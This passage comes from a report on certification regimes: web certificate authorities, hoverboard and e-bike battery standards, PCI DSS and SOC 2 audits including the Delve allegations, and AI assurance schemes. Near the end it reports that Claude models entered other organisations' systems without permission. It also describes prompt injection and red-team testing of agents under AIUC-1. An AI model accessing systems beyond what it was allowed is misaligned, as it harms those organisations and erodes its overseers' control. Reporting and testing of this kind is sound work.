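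Shoppers mostly did not notice the green display. In a 2007 laboratory study with 27 participants, those without training overlooked it and were no better at spotting fake sites. Those who had read the browser's help file were more likely to accept both real and fake sites as genuine. Google's researchers later hid the display from some Chrome users in a much larger experiment, and most measures of what people did on the sites stayed the same.

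The display could also mislead people who did notice it. In 2017 a researcher registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky for a small fee and obtained a valid certificate with the same name as the well-known payments company. The authority had followed the rules, since the Kentucky company existed, but company names, unlike domain names, are not unique.

In autumn 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the company name from the address bar to a panel that opens only when a user clicks. The green name had contained real information but hardly changed anyone's behaviour, whereas website seals had increased sales but revealed little. Certificate authorities objected that browser makers had never taught people what the display meant, but the 2007 result suggests that a little teaching might have made things worse.

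### Shorter lifetimes

Revocation, the usual remedy for a bad certificate, often fails because many programs do not check for it, or accept the certificate anyway when they cannot get an answer. An expiry date works as long as the program's clock is right, so browser makers have pushed for shorter lifetimes. Until 2015 a certificate could last five years. The limit fell in steps to 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

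Shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen website key. They also make it easier to shut out an authority, because its last certificates will expire within seven weeks of a cut-off date instead of 13 months. Website owners will have to automate renewal or replace certificates by hand eight times a year. Automation is already common. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued free 90-day certificates since 2015, and Ristić, who writes a newsletter on web encryption, reported in January 2026 that Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates were generally available.

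Shorter lifetimes for website certificates would not have helped with eMudhra. Its weak intermediate certificates were valid until 2040, and an attacker with their keys could have issued a new website certificate whenever the old one expired.

### Who checks the browser makers?

A few companies now set the conditions for issuing certificates, decide who has broken them and impose the penalty, and an authority cannot appeal to anyone outside them. Chrome alone accounts for roughly two thirds of web browsing. In 2019 the forum's authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates' validity to about a year, and Apple imposed the limit on its own the next year. On 3 December 2026 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key, a common type, citing the growing urgency of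 moving to newer cryptography. Websites had about 15 weeks to replace these certificates, although the authorities had done nothing wrong.

Google also has a conflict of interest, since it runs its own certificate authority and can shut out competitors. Mozilla provides a useful second opinion, but most of its income comes from a search deal with Google.

The record of removals is mostly reassuring about favouritism by browser makers. They published their reasons, and outsiders could check much of the evidence in the logs or in Mozilla's case files, which also cover failures by Google's authority. The removals included Symantec and Entrust, both large American companies, so they were not limited to small foreign ones. But favouritism would be easiest to hide in the failures that browser makers overlooked, and the record of removals does not include those.

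Like the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, browser makers have more reason to avoid being too lenient than too strict, because website owners do the work of switching certificate authorities. InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities, told its members on 10 November 2026 that its eMudhra-based service was "no longer viable", and later asked them to replace affected certificates by 16 November. Two Indian government websites also failed to load in Firefox, according to reports that Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) connects to the case.

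Governments have begun to object to this power. India's technology ministry defended eMudhra and accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering". A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that European governments have approved. According to *OpenID for European Digital Identity*, critics feared this requirement would replace browser makers' expertise, and a later amendment was supposed to protect the browser makers' freedom to keep the web secure.

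DigiNotar is a strong precedent for the critics, because it supplied the Dutch government and had passed the audits that European rules required. Browser makers protected the public by removing it, and if the law had made them wait for a government's permission, Iranian Gmail users would have been exposed for longer. An independent appeal after a removal would be a safer check on browser makers' power than a duty to accept an authority beforehand.

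## Hoverboard and e-bike fires, 2015–2026

Browser makers blocked eMudhra's weak certificates within hours of learning about them, but an unsafe battery stays in use until its owner discards it or it catches fire. Certifying new batteries therefore does nothing about the bad ones people already have. Regulators faced this problem with hoverboards, the two-wheeled boards that riders steer by leaning, and then with e-bikes. The hoverboard market collapsed and certification followed, much as had happened with video games. E-bikes also caused fires, but people kept buying them.

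### How hoverboards lost their market

Hoverboards became a popular gift in 2015. Many sellers imported similar-looking boards, and shoppers could not see the battery inside. In December, after months of reported fires, Amazon and Overstock removed hoverboards from their sites, and around the same time the four largest American airlines banned them from flights, according to Design World's *Feds continue crackdown on exploding counterfeit hoverboards* (2016). Nobody seems to have published reliable sales figures for those months, so it is uncertain how far sales fell. But Amazon's decision affected careful sellers as well as careless ones, just before Christmas.

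Between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for household goods, received 52 reports of hoverboard fires. The damage came to more than $2 million and included two destroyed homes, according to In Compliance's *CPSC Issues Notice on Hoverboards*.

Fires were rare enough that most sellers would never have heard of one. Firms later recalled about 501,000 boards after 99 reported incidents, or roughly one for every 5,000 boards. At that rate, a shop that had sold 500 boards had about a 90% chance of having had no incidents. Some fires surely went unreported, but a shop could not have identified the bad brands from its own experience.

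### Why certified cells were not enough

Standards for lithium-ion cells and for chargers already existed, and Amazon had asked sellers for proof of compliance. But a manufacturer can build a dangerous hoverboard from safe parts. A typical 36-volt battery has ten cells in series. Each is full at 4.2 volts, so the charger stops at 42 volts. A cell that has worn faster than the others fills up first. It could reach 5.1 volts while the other nine are at 4.1, and the total would still be 42. Overcharging can set off thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can cool and then burns.

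All ten cells may have passed their own tests. A circuit that measures each cell separately can prevent the fire by cutting off the charger, but testing a single cell can't show whether the finished board has such a circuit.

In February 2016 Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published UL 2272, which covers the motor system, battery and charger together. The laboratory overcharges the battery, short-circuits it and charges it with its cells out of balance. It also shakes and drops the board, exposes it to water, and locks the motor to see whether anything overheats. Intertek's *The Balancing Act of Hoverboard Safety* (2016), a guide from a rival laboratory, adds that wires need protection against wear and that the charging plug must not fit backwards. The cells must also pass separate tests.

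The first version was UL's own document. The first full edition, an official standard in both the United States and Canada, followed in November 2016, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Standards Matter*. UL told buyers in *A New Certification for Next Generation Self-Balancing Scooters* (2016) that the tests did not cover performance, reliability or rider safety, so a certified board could still be unsafe to ride.

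### The CPSC's letter and the recalls

In a letter dated 18 February 2016, Howell (2016), the acting head of the CPSC's compliance office, urged makers, importers and retailers to ensure that their hoverboards met UL 2272. The standard was voluntary, but sellers who ignored it risked having their stock seized, according to Claims Journal (2016). The agency's *Hoverboard Safety Alert* also warned shoppers that a certified battery pack or charger did not make the whole board compliant.

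The CPSC's letter came close to a ban because no hoverboard had yet been certified. Sellers who wanted to follow its advice had no hoverboards to sell for almost three months, until UL (2016) announced the first certification on 10 May, for a model by Ninebot, the owner of Segway.

On 6 July 2016, ten firms recalled 501,000 hoverboards, 267,000 of them Swagway's (CPSC, *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard*, 2016). Owners could get a refund, repair or replacement, depending on the model. Certified hoverboards returned to large retailers later that year.

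Fires continued. Kaye (2018), in a letter that replaced Howell's, described one that local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard that did not meet the standard. Kaye wrote that compliance "significantly reduces" the risk of injury and death, but the surviving argument for this relies more on how the tests work than on a count of fires. Between January 2021 and November 2022, the CPSC knew of 19 deaths in fires involving small electric vehicles, 11 of them involving hoverboards. Fatal hoverboard fires were therefore still happening five years after the recall. The boards may have been old or uncertified, but the total does not separate them from certified ones.

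### Fake UL marks

UL marks appeared on hoverboards before UL had certified any. In January 2016 customs officers in Chicago announced they had seized more than 16,000 boards, many with false UL marks and some with fake Samsung logos, according to Consumerist's *U.S. Customs Officials Seize More Than 16,000 Counterfeit Hoverboards In Chicago* (2016). William Ferrara, who ran the Chicago operation, said the marks gave buyers a "false sense of security". Fox 11's *15K counterfeit hoverboards seized in 4 months* reports that customs officers at the Los Angeles ports seized another 15,000 counterfeit boards in about four months.

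Buyers can't tell from using a hoverboard whether its mark is forged, so UL added a holographic label that was harder to copy. The CPSC told shoppers to be suspicious of unusually low prices and not to buy from kiosks or second-hand sellers without proof of compliance.

The forgeries made it easier for customs officers to act, because they could seize a board for carrying a fake trademark without first proving that its battery was dangerous. An importer who used no mark would have avoided that charge, though the CPSC could still act against the board.

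### New York makes the standards compulsory

New York State legalised e-bikes in 2020, and many delivery workers bought them during the pandemic. Battery fires increased soon afterwards. In December 2022 the CPSC wrote to more than 2,000 makers and importers of e-bikes, scooters and hoverboards, asking them to follow the relevant UL standards and warning of possible enforcement if they did not, although the standards were still legally voluntary.

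New York City went further with Local Law 39, which Mayor Eric Adams signed in March 2023. From 16 September that year, businesses could sell, lease or rent out only devices that an accredited laboratory had certified. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, e-bikes must meet UL 2849, which covers the whole electrical system, scooters must meet UL 2272, and batteries must meet UL 2271. UL 2271 is stricter than a test of single cells, but a customer can still connect a certified replacement battery to the wrong charger.

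UL's three organisations praised the law in a statement (UL, 2023). They had an obvious interest in it, since it made UL's voluntary standards a condition of sale in the country's largest city. Other laboratories could also do the testing, and there was disagreement over which ones should qualify. At a DCWP hearing, one witness objected that accreditation as an ordinary testing laboratory did not require engineers qualified to apply the UL standards. The final rule still let laboratories qualify through international accreditation.

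At first the consumer department enforced the law. In 2024 the city raised the penalties and gave the fire department (FDNY) the power to enforce it too. Officials could close a shop after three violations in three years.

Compliance was still patchy. Inspectors visited more than 200 shops in August and September 2026 and found 136 violations, according to FireRescue1's *NYC e-bike shop sweep finds 136 violations amid deadly battery fires* (2026). Some were for uncertified batteries, but others were for illegally fast e-bikes or missing safety information, so the figure does not mean most of the shops sold dangerous batteries.

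### Fires, injuries and deaths

The 2022 figures below come from Bicycle Retailer and Industry News (2023), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2024) and its 2025 edition. The 2025 totals come from Khalifeh (2026), *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze*. The 2025 count of fires in buildings and the 2026 figures come from an interview with FDNY leaders by Hanssen, Webb and Shwe (2026), *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse*.

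| Year | Battery fires | Of these, in buildings | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 220 | 162 | 147 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 178 | 150 | 18 |
| 2024 | 279 | 144 | 99 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 149 by late November | 51 | 1 |
| 2026, to late November | 423 | 161 | not given | 9 |

Deaths fell sharply after the law took effect, which suggests certification helped, but the number of fires rose every year and by November 2026 was 65% higher than at the same point in 2025. More e-bikes would cause more fires even if each battery were safer, and nobody can calculate the risk per bike without a reliable count of e-bikes in use.

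Yearly death counts are also a poor measure, because a single fire can kill a whole family. In autumn 2026, one fire killed four people, and eight days later another, in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, killed six. Investigators found a lithium-ion battery at the Sunset Park fire but had not confirmed it as the cause. The nine deaths in the table probably exclude this fire, because five people had died by mid-October and the first fire brought the total to nine.

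### Who deserves the credit?

The fire department has mostly credited its own work. In January 2025 it attributed the fall in deaths to safety messages, inspections, community outreach and a $1 million advertising campaign, and did not mention certification (FDNY, 2025). By November 2026 its first deputy commissioner, Daniel Flynn, was also praising the ban on uncertified batteries, though it was the informational campaign that he called effective.

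The 2024 figures support the department's account. Fires in buildings fell by 34 while fires elsewhere rose by 45. Advice to charge and store e-bikes outdoors would produce this shift, whereas safer batteries should reduce fires in both places. Inspectors also carried out 585 inspections in 2024, up from 467 the year before.

That explanation fits 2025 less well. Fires in buildings had passed the previous year's total by late November, yet only one person died all year. Some of this was probably luck, but luck is a less convincing explanation for the drop in injuries, which fell by almost half. Perhaps more people had followed the department's advice to keep e-bikes away from the door they would need to escape through.

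Flynn blames the 2026 increase on careless disposal and better reporting. *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that batteries had caused fires in 76 city sanitation trucks by October, compared with 55 in all of 2025. The rise in truck fires accounts for only a small part of the overall increase.

Lebowitz also quotes people in the battery business who think that old batteries are failing in large numbers. Two of them have a financial interest in this view, because they sell a battery-swapping service and a device that detects failing batteries. If they are right, the fires do not show that the law failed, since it never applied to batteries that people had already bought. But old batteries probably do not explain all the fires. If a battery lasts 800 charges, a delivery worker who charges it twice a day wears it out in little over a year. Many of the batteries that delivery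 workers were using in 2026 must therefore have been sold after the ban, unless someone had repaired them or passed them on.

Online sales are one likely source of uncertified batteries. After a fatal Brooklyn fire in 2024, officials told CBS News that the battery had come from an online seller and did not appear to be certified. City inspectors can check local shops but not overseas warehouses.

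A trade-in scheme could remove the old batteries that a sales ban leaves behind. The city council passed a law in 2023 requiring one, but the city ran it only in 2025 before discontinuing it (The Riverdale Press, *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety*, 2026). Deaths were lowest in the year it ran, but we can't infer much from that without knowing how many batteries people handed in. In *GET OUT* (2026), Komanoff argues that repeated crackdowns have changed little and wants the city to confiscate substandard batteries, using a surcharge to fund the work.

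Certification probably does make a battery safer, given what the laboratories test, but New York's totals cannot show how much safer. A direct test would compare the certified share of batteries that burned with the certified share of batteries in use. If half the batteries in use were certified but only a tenth of those that burned were, an uncertified battery would be nine times as likely to catch fire as a certified one. The city does not seem to have published such a comparison, and a fire may destroy the label investigators would need to tell whether a battery was certified.

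New York City is tightening its rules. *Bill would make it easier for officials to close NYC shops* (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026) describes a November 2026 bill that would let officials close a shop after two violations in two years. In December the council passed six e-bike safety bills. Fire officials also want federal rules that would stop dangerous batteries at the border. The CPSC has proposed a national standard, but *New York lawmakers press federal agency on e-bike battery safety rule* (2026) reports that in October 2026 three members of Congress from New York were still urging the agency to finish it.

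## Payment-card and SOC 2 security audits, 2004–2026

A company's computer network changes almost daily, so a security auditor's findings can be out of date within weeks, whereas a certified battery leaves the factory with the circuit that a laboratory tested. Two schemes dominate these security audits. Card companies require shops and payment processors to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's safeguards. Neither scheme followed a market collapse. Card companies created PCI DSS to reduce fraud, and SOC 2 grew out of reports that accountants already wrote on outsourced services such as payroll.

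### How the card companies enforce their standard

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004, and two years later set up a council to maintain it. It has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, restricting who can see them and testing security regularly.

Each card network imposes the standard by contract on the banks that handle payments for shops, and the banks write it into their own contracts with the shops. If thieves steal card data from a shop that broke the rules, the network can charge the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. A shop with more than six million Visa payments a year needs a yearly assessment, usually by an assessor the council has approved. Most smaller shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

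The shop chooses and pays the assessor. The council can expel a bad assessor, but the cost of a theft falls mainly on the shop and the banks that issued the stolen cards. The networks could be strict about which shops they accept, but they earn money on every payment and would lose a lot by shutting out a large retailer.

### Heartland, Target and the industry's reply

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops and restaurants, passed its payment-card security assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced a breach, and prosecutors later estimated that about 130 million cards were stolen. The thieves had entered its corporate network in late 2007 through a flaw in a web page, so they were probably already inside when it passed. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, thieves entered its network with a password stolen from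 a refrigeration contractor and planted software on its tills that copied 40 million card numbers.

The card industry replied that a company can pass an assessment and then stop following the rules. In March 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors for about two months, but Heartland kept processing Visa cards during that time.

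Some evidence supports this reply. Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. It also said that none of the breached companies it had investigated in ten years was compliant when it was breached. If 29% of companies are compliant at any moment and compliance does not affect the risk of a breach, the chance that 20 breached companies would all be non-compliant is about one in 1,000.

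But investigators who arrive after a theft know that something went wrong, and one lapse among hundreds of requirements makes a company non-compliant. That makes the industry's reply very hard to disprove. The reply also benefits the card networks, which can recover more money from a shop that broke the rules. In 2013 the retailer Genesco sued Visa to get back more than $13 million, arguing that Visa had no good reason to think Genesco had been non-compliant.

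Heartland's case also exposed a gap in the standard, which did not require companies to encrypt card numbers crossing their internal networks. The thieves copied the numbers there. If the reply is right, banks and customers can infer little from a passed assessment about a company's compliance during the rest of the year.

The assessors lost much less than the companies they had passed. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, and Target up to $67 million. Two banks sued the security firm they said had assessed Target, but soon withdrew the claim.

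### What a SOC 2 report covers

PCI DSS is a fixed list of rules, whereas a company preparing for SOC 2 chooses its own controls, the safeguards it says it operates. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria those controls have to meet in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system does its job correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others.

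One criterion, for example, requires a company to remove access that people no longer need. One company may promise to close a former employee's accounts within a day, and another within a week. The accountant judges whether the promise meets the criterion, then tests whether the company kept it.

A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is therefore better at catching the lapses that the card industry blamed for its breaches, provided the accountant examines evidence from the whole period.

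SOC 2 has no pass mark. The accountant can give a clean opinion, a qualified one (clean apart from a stated problem) or an adverse one, and lists any failed tests.

### A badge that few buyers read

The AICPA introduced SOC 2 reports in 2011. According to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's magazine *Journal of Accountancy*, a SOC 2 report is restricted to readers who know enough about the supplier's system to understand it. Everyone else sees a logo or the words "SOC 2 compliant" on a website, although accountants never use the term "compliance" in these examinations. Two suppliers can both advertise SOC 2 even if one has a clean opinion on all its products over a year and the other has a qualified opinion on one product over three months.

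Even the buyers who receive the report may not open it. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand a report, relax when it arrives and move on. A customer of the compliance company Delve, whose post is described below, found that quite a few large buyers never looked at the report, but others asked for the supporting documents. The customer's company could not produce them and lost several deals.

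Demand for SOC 2 reports spreads from company to company, as it did for software quality certificates. Some buyers of AI products now want SOC 2 paired with AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents. A young company often needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale and has little reason to pay for a tougher examination if its customers won't notice the difference. When Delve raised $32 million in 2025, its chief operating officer said that "getting compliant faster unblocks deals", according to Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*.

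### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, was one of dozens of companies selling software to help clients prepare for such audits. The software can save work because an accountant can pull settings directly from a client's systems instead of collecting screenshots.

In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred Delve customers that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak to customers, blamed human error and said the reports were valid. In March 2026 an anonymous customer working with others accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions in advance, in a post titled *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026).

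| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Accountant | Delve wrote it, and the accountant signed |
| Statement that the report is accurate | Company | Company signed a template |
| Description of the system | Company | Mostly a Delve template, often untrue |
| List of controls | Company, often with an adviser | Same list for almost every customer |
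| Tests and results | Accountant | Delve wrote them before any testing |

DeepDelver found that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software, in the part where each company describes its own system. Press coverage often overstates this finding, saying that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. The shared sentence proves little by itself, because customers who start from the same template will have some sentences in common.

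The 259 Type II reports in the leak are stronger evidence. DeepDelver found the same test results in all of them, including a sentence missing the same word. According to every report, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If 99% of companies keep every customer during an audit period, the chance that all 259 did is about 7%, and if 95% do, it is about one in 600,000.

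Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system. One draft had one accounting firm's cover and another firm's licence number. DeepDelver also knew first-hand that its own company's report recorded no problems in tests of daily backups and regular board meetings, although the company made no daily backups and held no board meetings.

The software company Lovable's report doesn't fit the pattern. Lovable had a different auditor, and DeepDelver accepted that the report's tests were specific to the company.

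### Delve's denial and what is still unproved

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* said that licensed, independent auditors tested the controls and issued every final report. It said that Delve only supplied templates, which came from the auditors, and that customers were responsible for correcting them. It also said that standard frameworks naturally produced similar reports and that customers could choose an auditor from outside Delve's network.

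A template explains why the tests were worded alike, but not why it already contained the results. By Delve's account, customers received a draft before the auditors tested the controls. The dispute is therefore about whether the auditors replaced those results in the final reports. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the published versions and found that only a signature had been added. Settling the dispute would require the auditors' working papers for many customers, which are not public.

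DeepDelver is not a neutral source, because its author was an unhappy customer who admits adopting minutes of a board meeting that never took place and keeping quiet while buyers relied on false answers. But the post linked to the leaked files, so outsiders could check the text comparisons.

Customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow said they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. On 4 April 2026 Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the company and Y Combinator, its start-up investor, had parted ways (Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup*). The split does not show whether the audits were sound, partly because Delve was separately accused of selling another company's open-source tool as its own work.

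Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) reports that a Delve employee later gave DeepDelver recordings and screenshots that contradict the denial. Captain Compliance advertises a rival platform and treats many of the allegations as fact, so its report is weak evidence.

Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a software tool whose developer, Berrie AI, had used Delve to obtain its SOC 2 report. The code helped them reach Mercor, a hiring company that held personal data on more than 40,000 people. Compliance Hub lists the case as *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp., Delve Technologies, Inc., and Berrie AI Incorporated*. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that a proper audit would have prevented the attack, because the hackers got in with credentials stolen through another compromised tool.

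As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the reports were false, and neither the AICPA nor any government agency appears to have published findings about Delve. The central accusation, that auditors signed conclusions Delve had written, remains an allegation. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on the reports may be legally liable.

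### Cheap evidence and auditors chosen by the platform

DeepDelver estimated that its company's Delve audit took about 4 hours plus 2 hours per employee, or 24 hours for a company of ten, and that doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiation, with a second audit included.

A low price does not by itself show fraud, because software can reduce the cost of collecting some evidence. Whether software also makes the evidence less reliable depends on where the evidence comes from. A setting copied directly from a company's cloud account is fairly hard to fake, but the only record of a board meeting is a document, and a program can write minutes for a meeting that never happened. Delve says it had more than 120 automated integrations, but DeepDelver counted 14 that fetched data and says the rest were forms for typed answers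 and screenshots.

Platforms also steer customers towards particular auditors. *Journal of Accountancy* warned about this in February 2026, before DeepDelver's post. It described software vendors with networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and marketing that implied thousands of reports a year. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went to the same two firms. Customers may have been free to choose another auditor, as Delve says, but few would have had a reason to.

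Such referrals weaken the usual argument that a certifier with many clients has little to lose by being honest. An accounting firm with 300 independent clients loses one fee in 300 if it offends one of them. If a single platform sent all 300, the firm could lose every client by refusing to sign one report.

In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors also got their work from a third party instead of the firms they examined, and their reports became more honest. But the researchers assigned auditors at random and had no stake in the results. A compliance platform wants its customers to get clean reports quickly, so moving the choice of auditor from the customer to the platform does not help.

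### Why peer review missed it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does not inspect SOC 2 work. The main check is peer review, the system that failed to catch Andersen's problems before Enron. An accounting firm still needs a review only once every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). A new firm's first review is usually due 18 months after it enrols (Pearlman, *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*), so buyers may take its enrolment as a sign of quality before anyone has reviewed its work. State licensing boards can also discipline accountants, but normally only after a complaint.

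A reviewer who reads only one file is unlikely to notice copying, because a templated report can look sensible on its own. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) acknowledges that one file is often not enough. Since May 2026, the AICPA has advised reviewers who see warning signs, such as unrealistically short timetables, to compare several reports, often about five, from different partners. It also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews in June. Its guidance does not name Delve.

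A reviewer who reads five files would easily catch a firm whose reports are all copies. If only three in ten are copies, a random five have a 47% chance of including at least two. A firm that signs 1,000 reports a year would also issue 3,000 between reviews, so five files are a tiny share of its work.

People in the profession already knew about the problem. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told *Journal of Accountancy* that anyone could take five reports from some firms and find them identical apart from the client's logo. But SOC 2 reports are confidential, so few people outside an audit firm see five of its reports. DeepDelver could compare hundreds only because of a leak. Web certificates, by contrast, are recorded in public logs that anyone can search.

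## AI assurance, 2021–2026: who certifies what

From 2021, governments, standards bodies and start-ups began to offer assurance for risks that SOC 2 examiners do not test, such as whether a stranger could talk a supplier's chatbot into handing over another customer's records. No market collapse prompted this, since AI use was growing every year. Sellers wanted to reassure business customers, and governments wanted the public to trust a technology they hoped to promote. By 2026 the largest developers also had to account for a series of security incidents.

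### Britain's plan for an assurance industry

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. The centre aimed for a thriving market in AI assurance within five years, modelled on accounting audits and cybersecurity. Buying assurance would be voluntary, but the plan was to encourage buyers to ask for it, standards bodies to write common criteria and regulators to explain what they expected.

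The 2024 government study *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists, and estimated that the sector contributed about £1 billion to the economy. These figures show demand, but the study did not test whether the assured systems were better than others.

In a second roadmap, published in September 2025, the government promised £11 million for new assurance methods and a group of experts to define the skills and ethics of the profession. It did not start licensing AI auditors, partly because the standards they would work to were still immature, so anyone in Britain could still sell an AI audit nearly four years after the first roadmap.

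### New York City's hiring audits

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers may use certain AI software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If the software selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%), the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Federal regulators have used a ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using software that scores 0.75 if it publishes the figure, though it may then face a discrimination lawsuit. The audit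 covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it does not check whether the software picks people who can do the job.

New York City's AI audit law took effect on 5 July 2023. By mid-September, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found only five companies' published results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Researchers later checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The finished study, *Null Compliance* (2024), covered 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, a similar rate.

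These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some used no such software and others could say the law did not apply to them. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the law covers only tools that play a predominant role in a decision, so an employer whose managers have the final say can decide for itself that it needs no audit. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell which explanation is right, whereas a city inspector who found no UL label on a wire knew how to respond.

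The published audits were also a biased sample. Most cleared the 0.8 threshold, although other research cited in the study suggested that many hiring tools would not. The researchers reasoned that employers published good results and withheld bad ones, which could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. If the city noticed that an employer had published nothing, it could impose a fine of up to $1,500 for each violation after the first. Each day counted as a separate violation, so a year of them could cost more than $500,000.

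The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which later enforced the e-bike battery law as well, was responsible for enforcing New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and mostly did not. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The potential cases are unproven, but the gap is too big to be explained by borderline judgments.

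Timko and Schmidt list other faults in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, including poor handling of complaints, incomplete records and little proactive checking by the department. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

### ISO/IEC 42001: the management system

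Three certification schemes now on sale take different approaches to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to an organisation. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, writes an AI policy, assigns responsibility for it, and assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on the public. It then chooses from a list of 38 controls and justifies any it leaves out. Auditors check that these arrangements exist and that staff follow them.

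The auditors do not have to test a model. A certified company, like a firm with an ISO 9001 certificate, can be well organised and still make a bad product. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025. It has since reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The certificate was never a guarantee against such incidents, but a customer might easily have read it as one.

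ISO/IEC 42001 has a stronger system for approving certifiers than its newer rivals. National accreditation bodies approve them, and the British certifier BSI, for example, has approval from the American, Dutch and British bodies. The American body granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specific rules for these certifiers, came out only in July 2025 (ISO (2025)), so for about ten months accreditors had to rely on general rules for certifying management systems.

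Organisations pay for their own certification. *Module 5*, from an online training course, describes a certificate that lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full audit before renewal. The certifier can suspend the certificate if the organisation has a major failing or refuses to cooperate. TUV USA's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* (2022), which covers the company's certificates in general, bars anyone who carried out the audits from deciding on a suspension. This keeps an auditor who has grown friendly with a client from making the decision, but the certifier still loses a fee if it drops the client.

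A yearly visit is reasonable for what the auditors check, because the certificate concerns procedures, which change less often than the models these companies release every few months.

### AIUC-1: agents, tests and insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as issuing refunds or writing and running code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. One risk it covers is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, for example an email telling it to forward the customer's files.

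An AIUC-1 assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps fix them. It then tests the agent with prompt injections and other attacks, trying to make it leak data, invent facts or use tools it should not. Finally, an outside firm such as Schellman or BSI audits the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit takes place every year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba.

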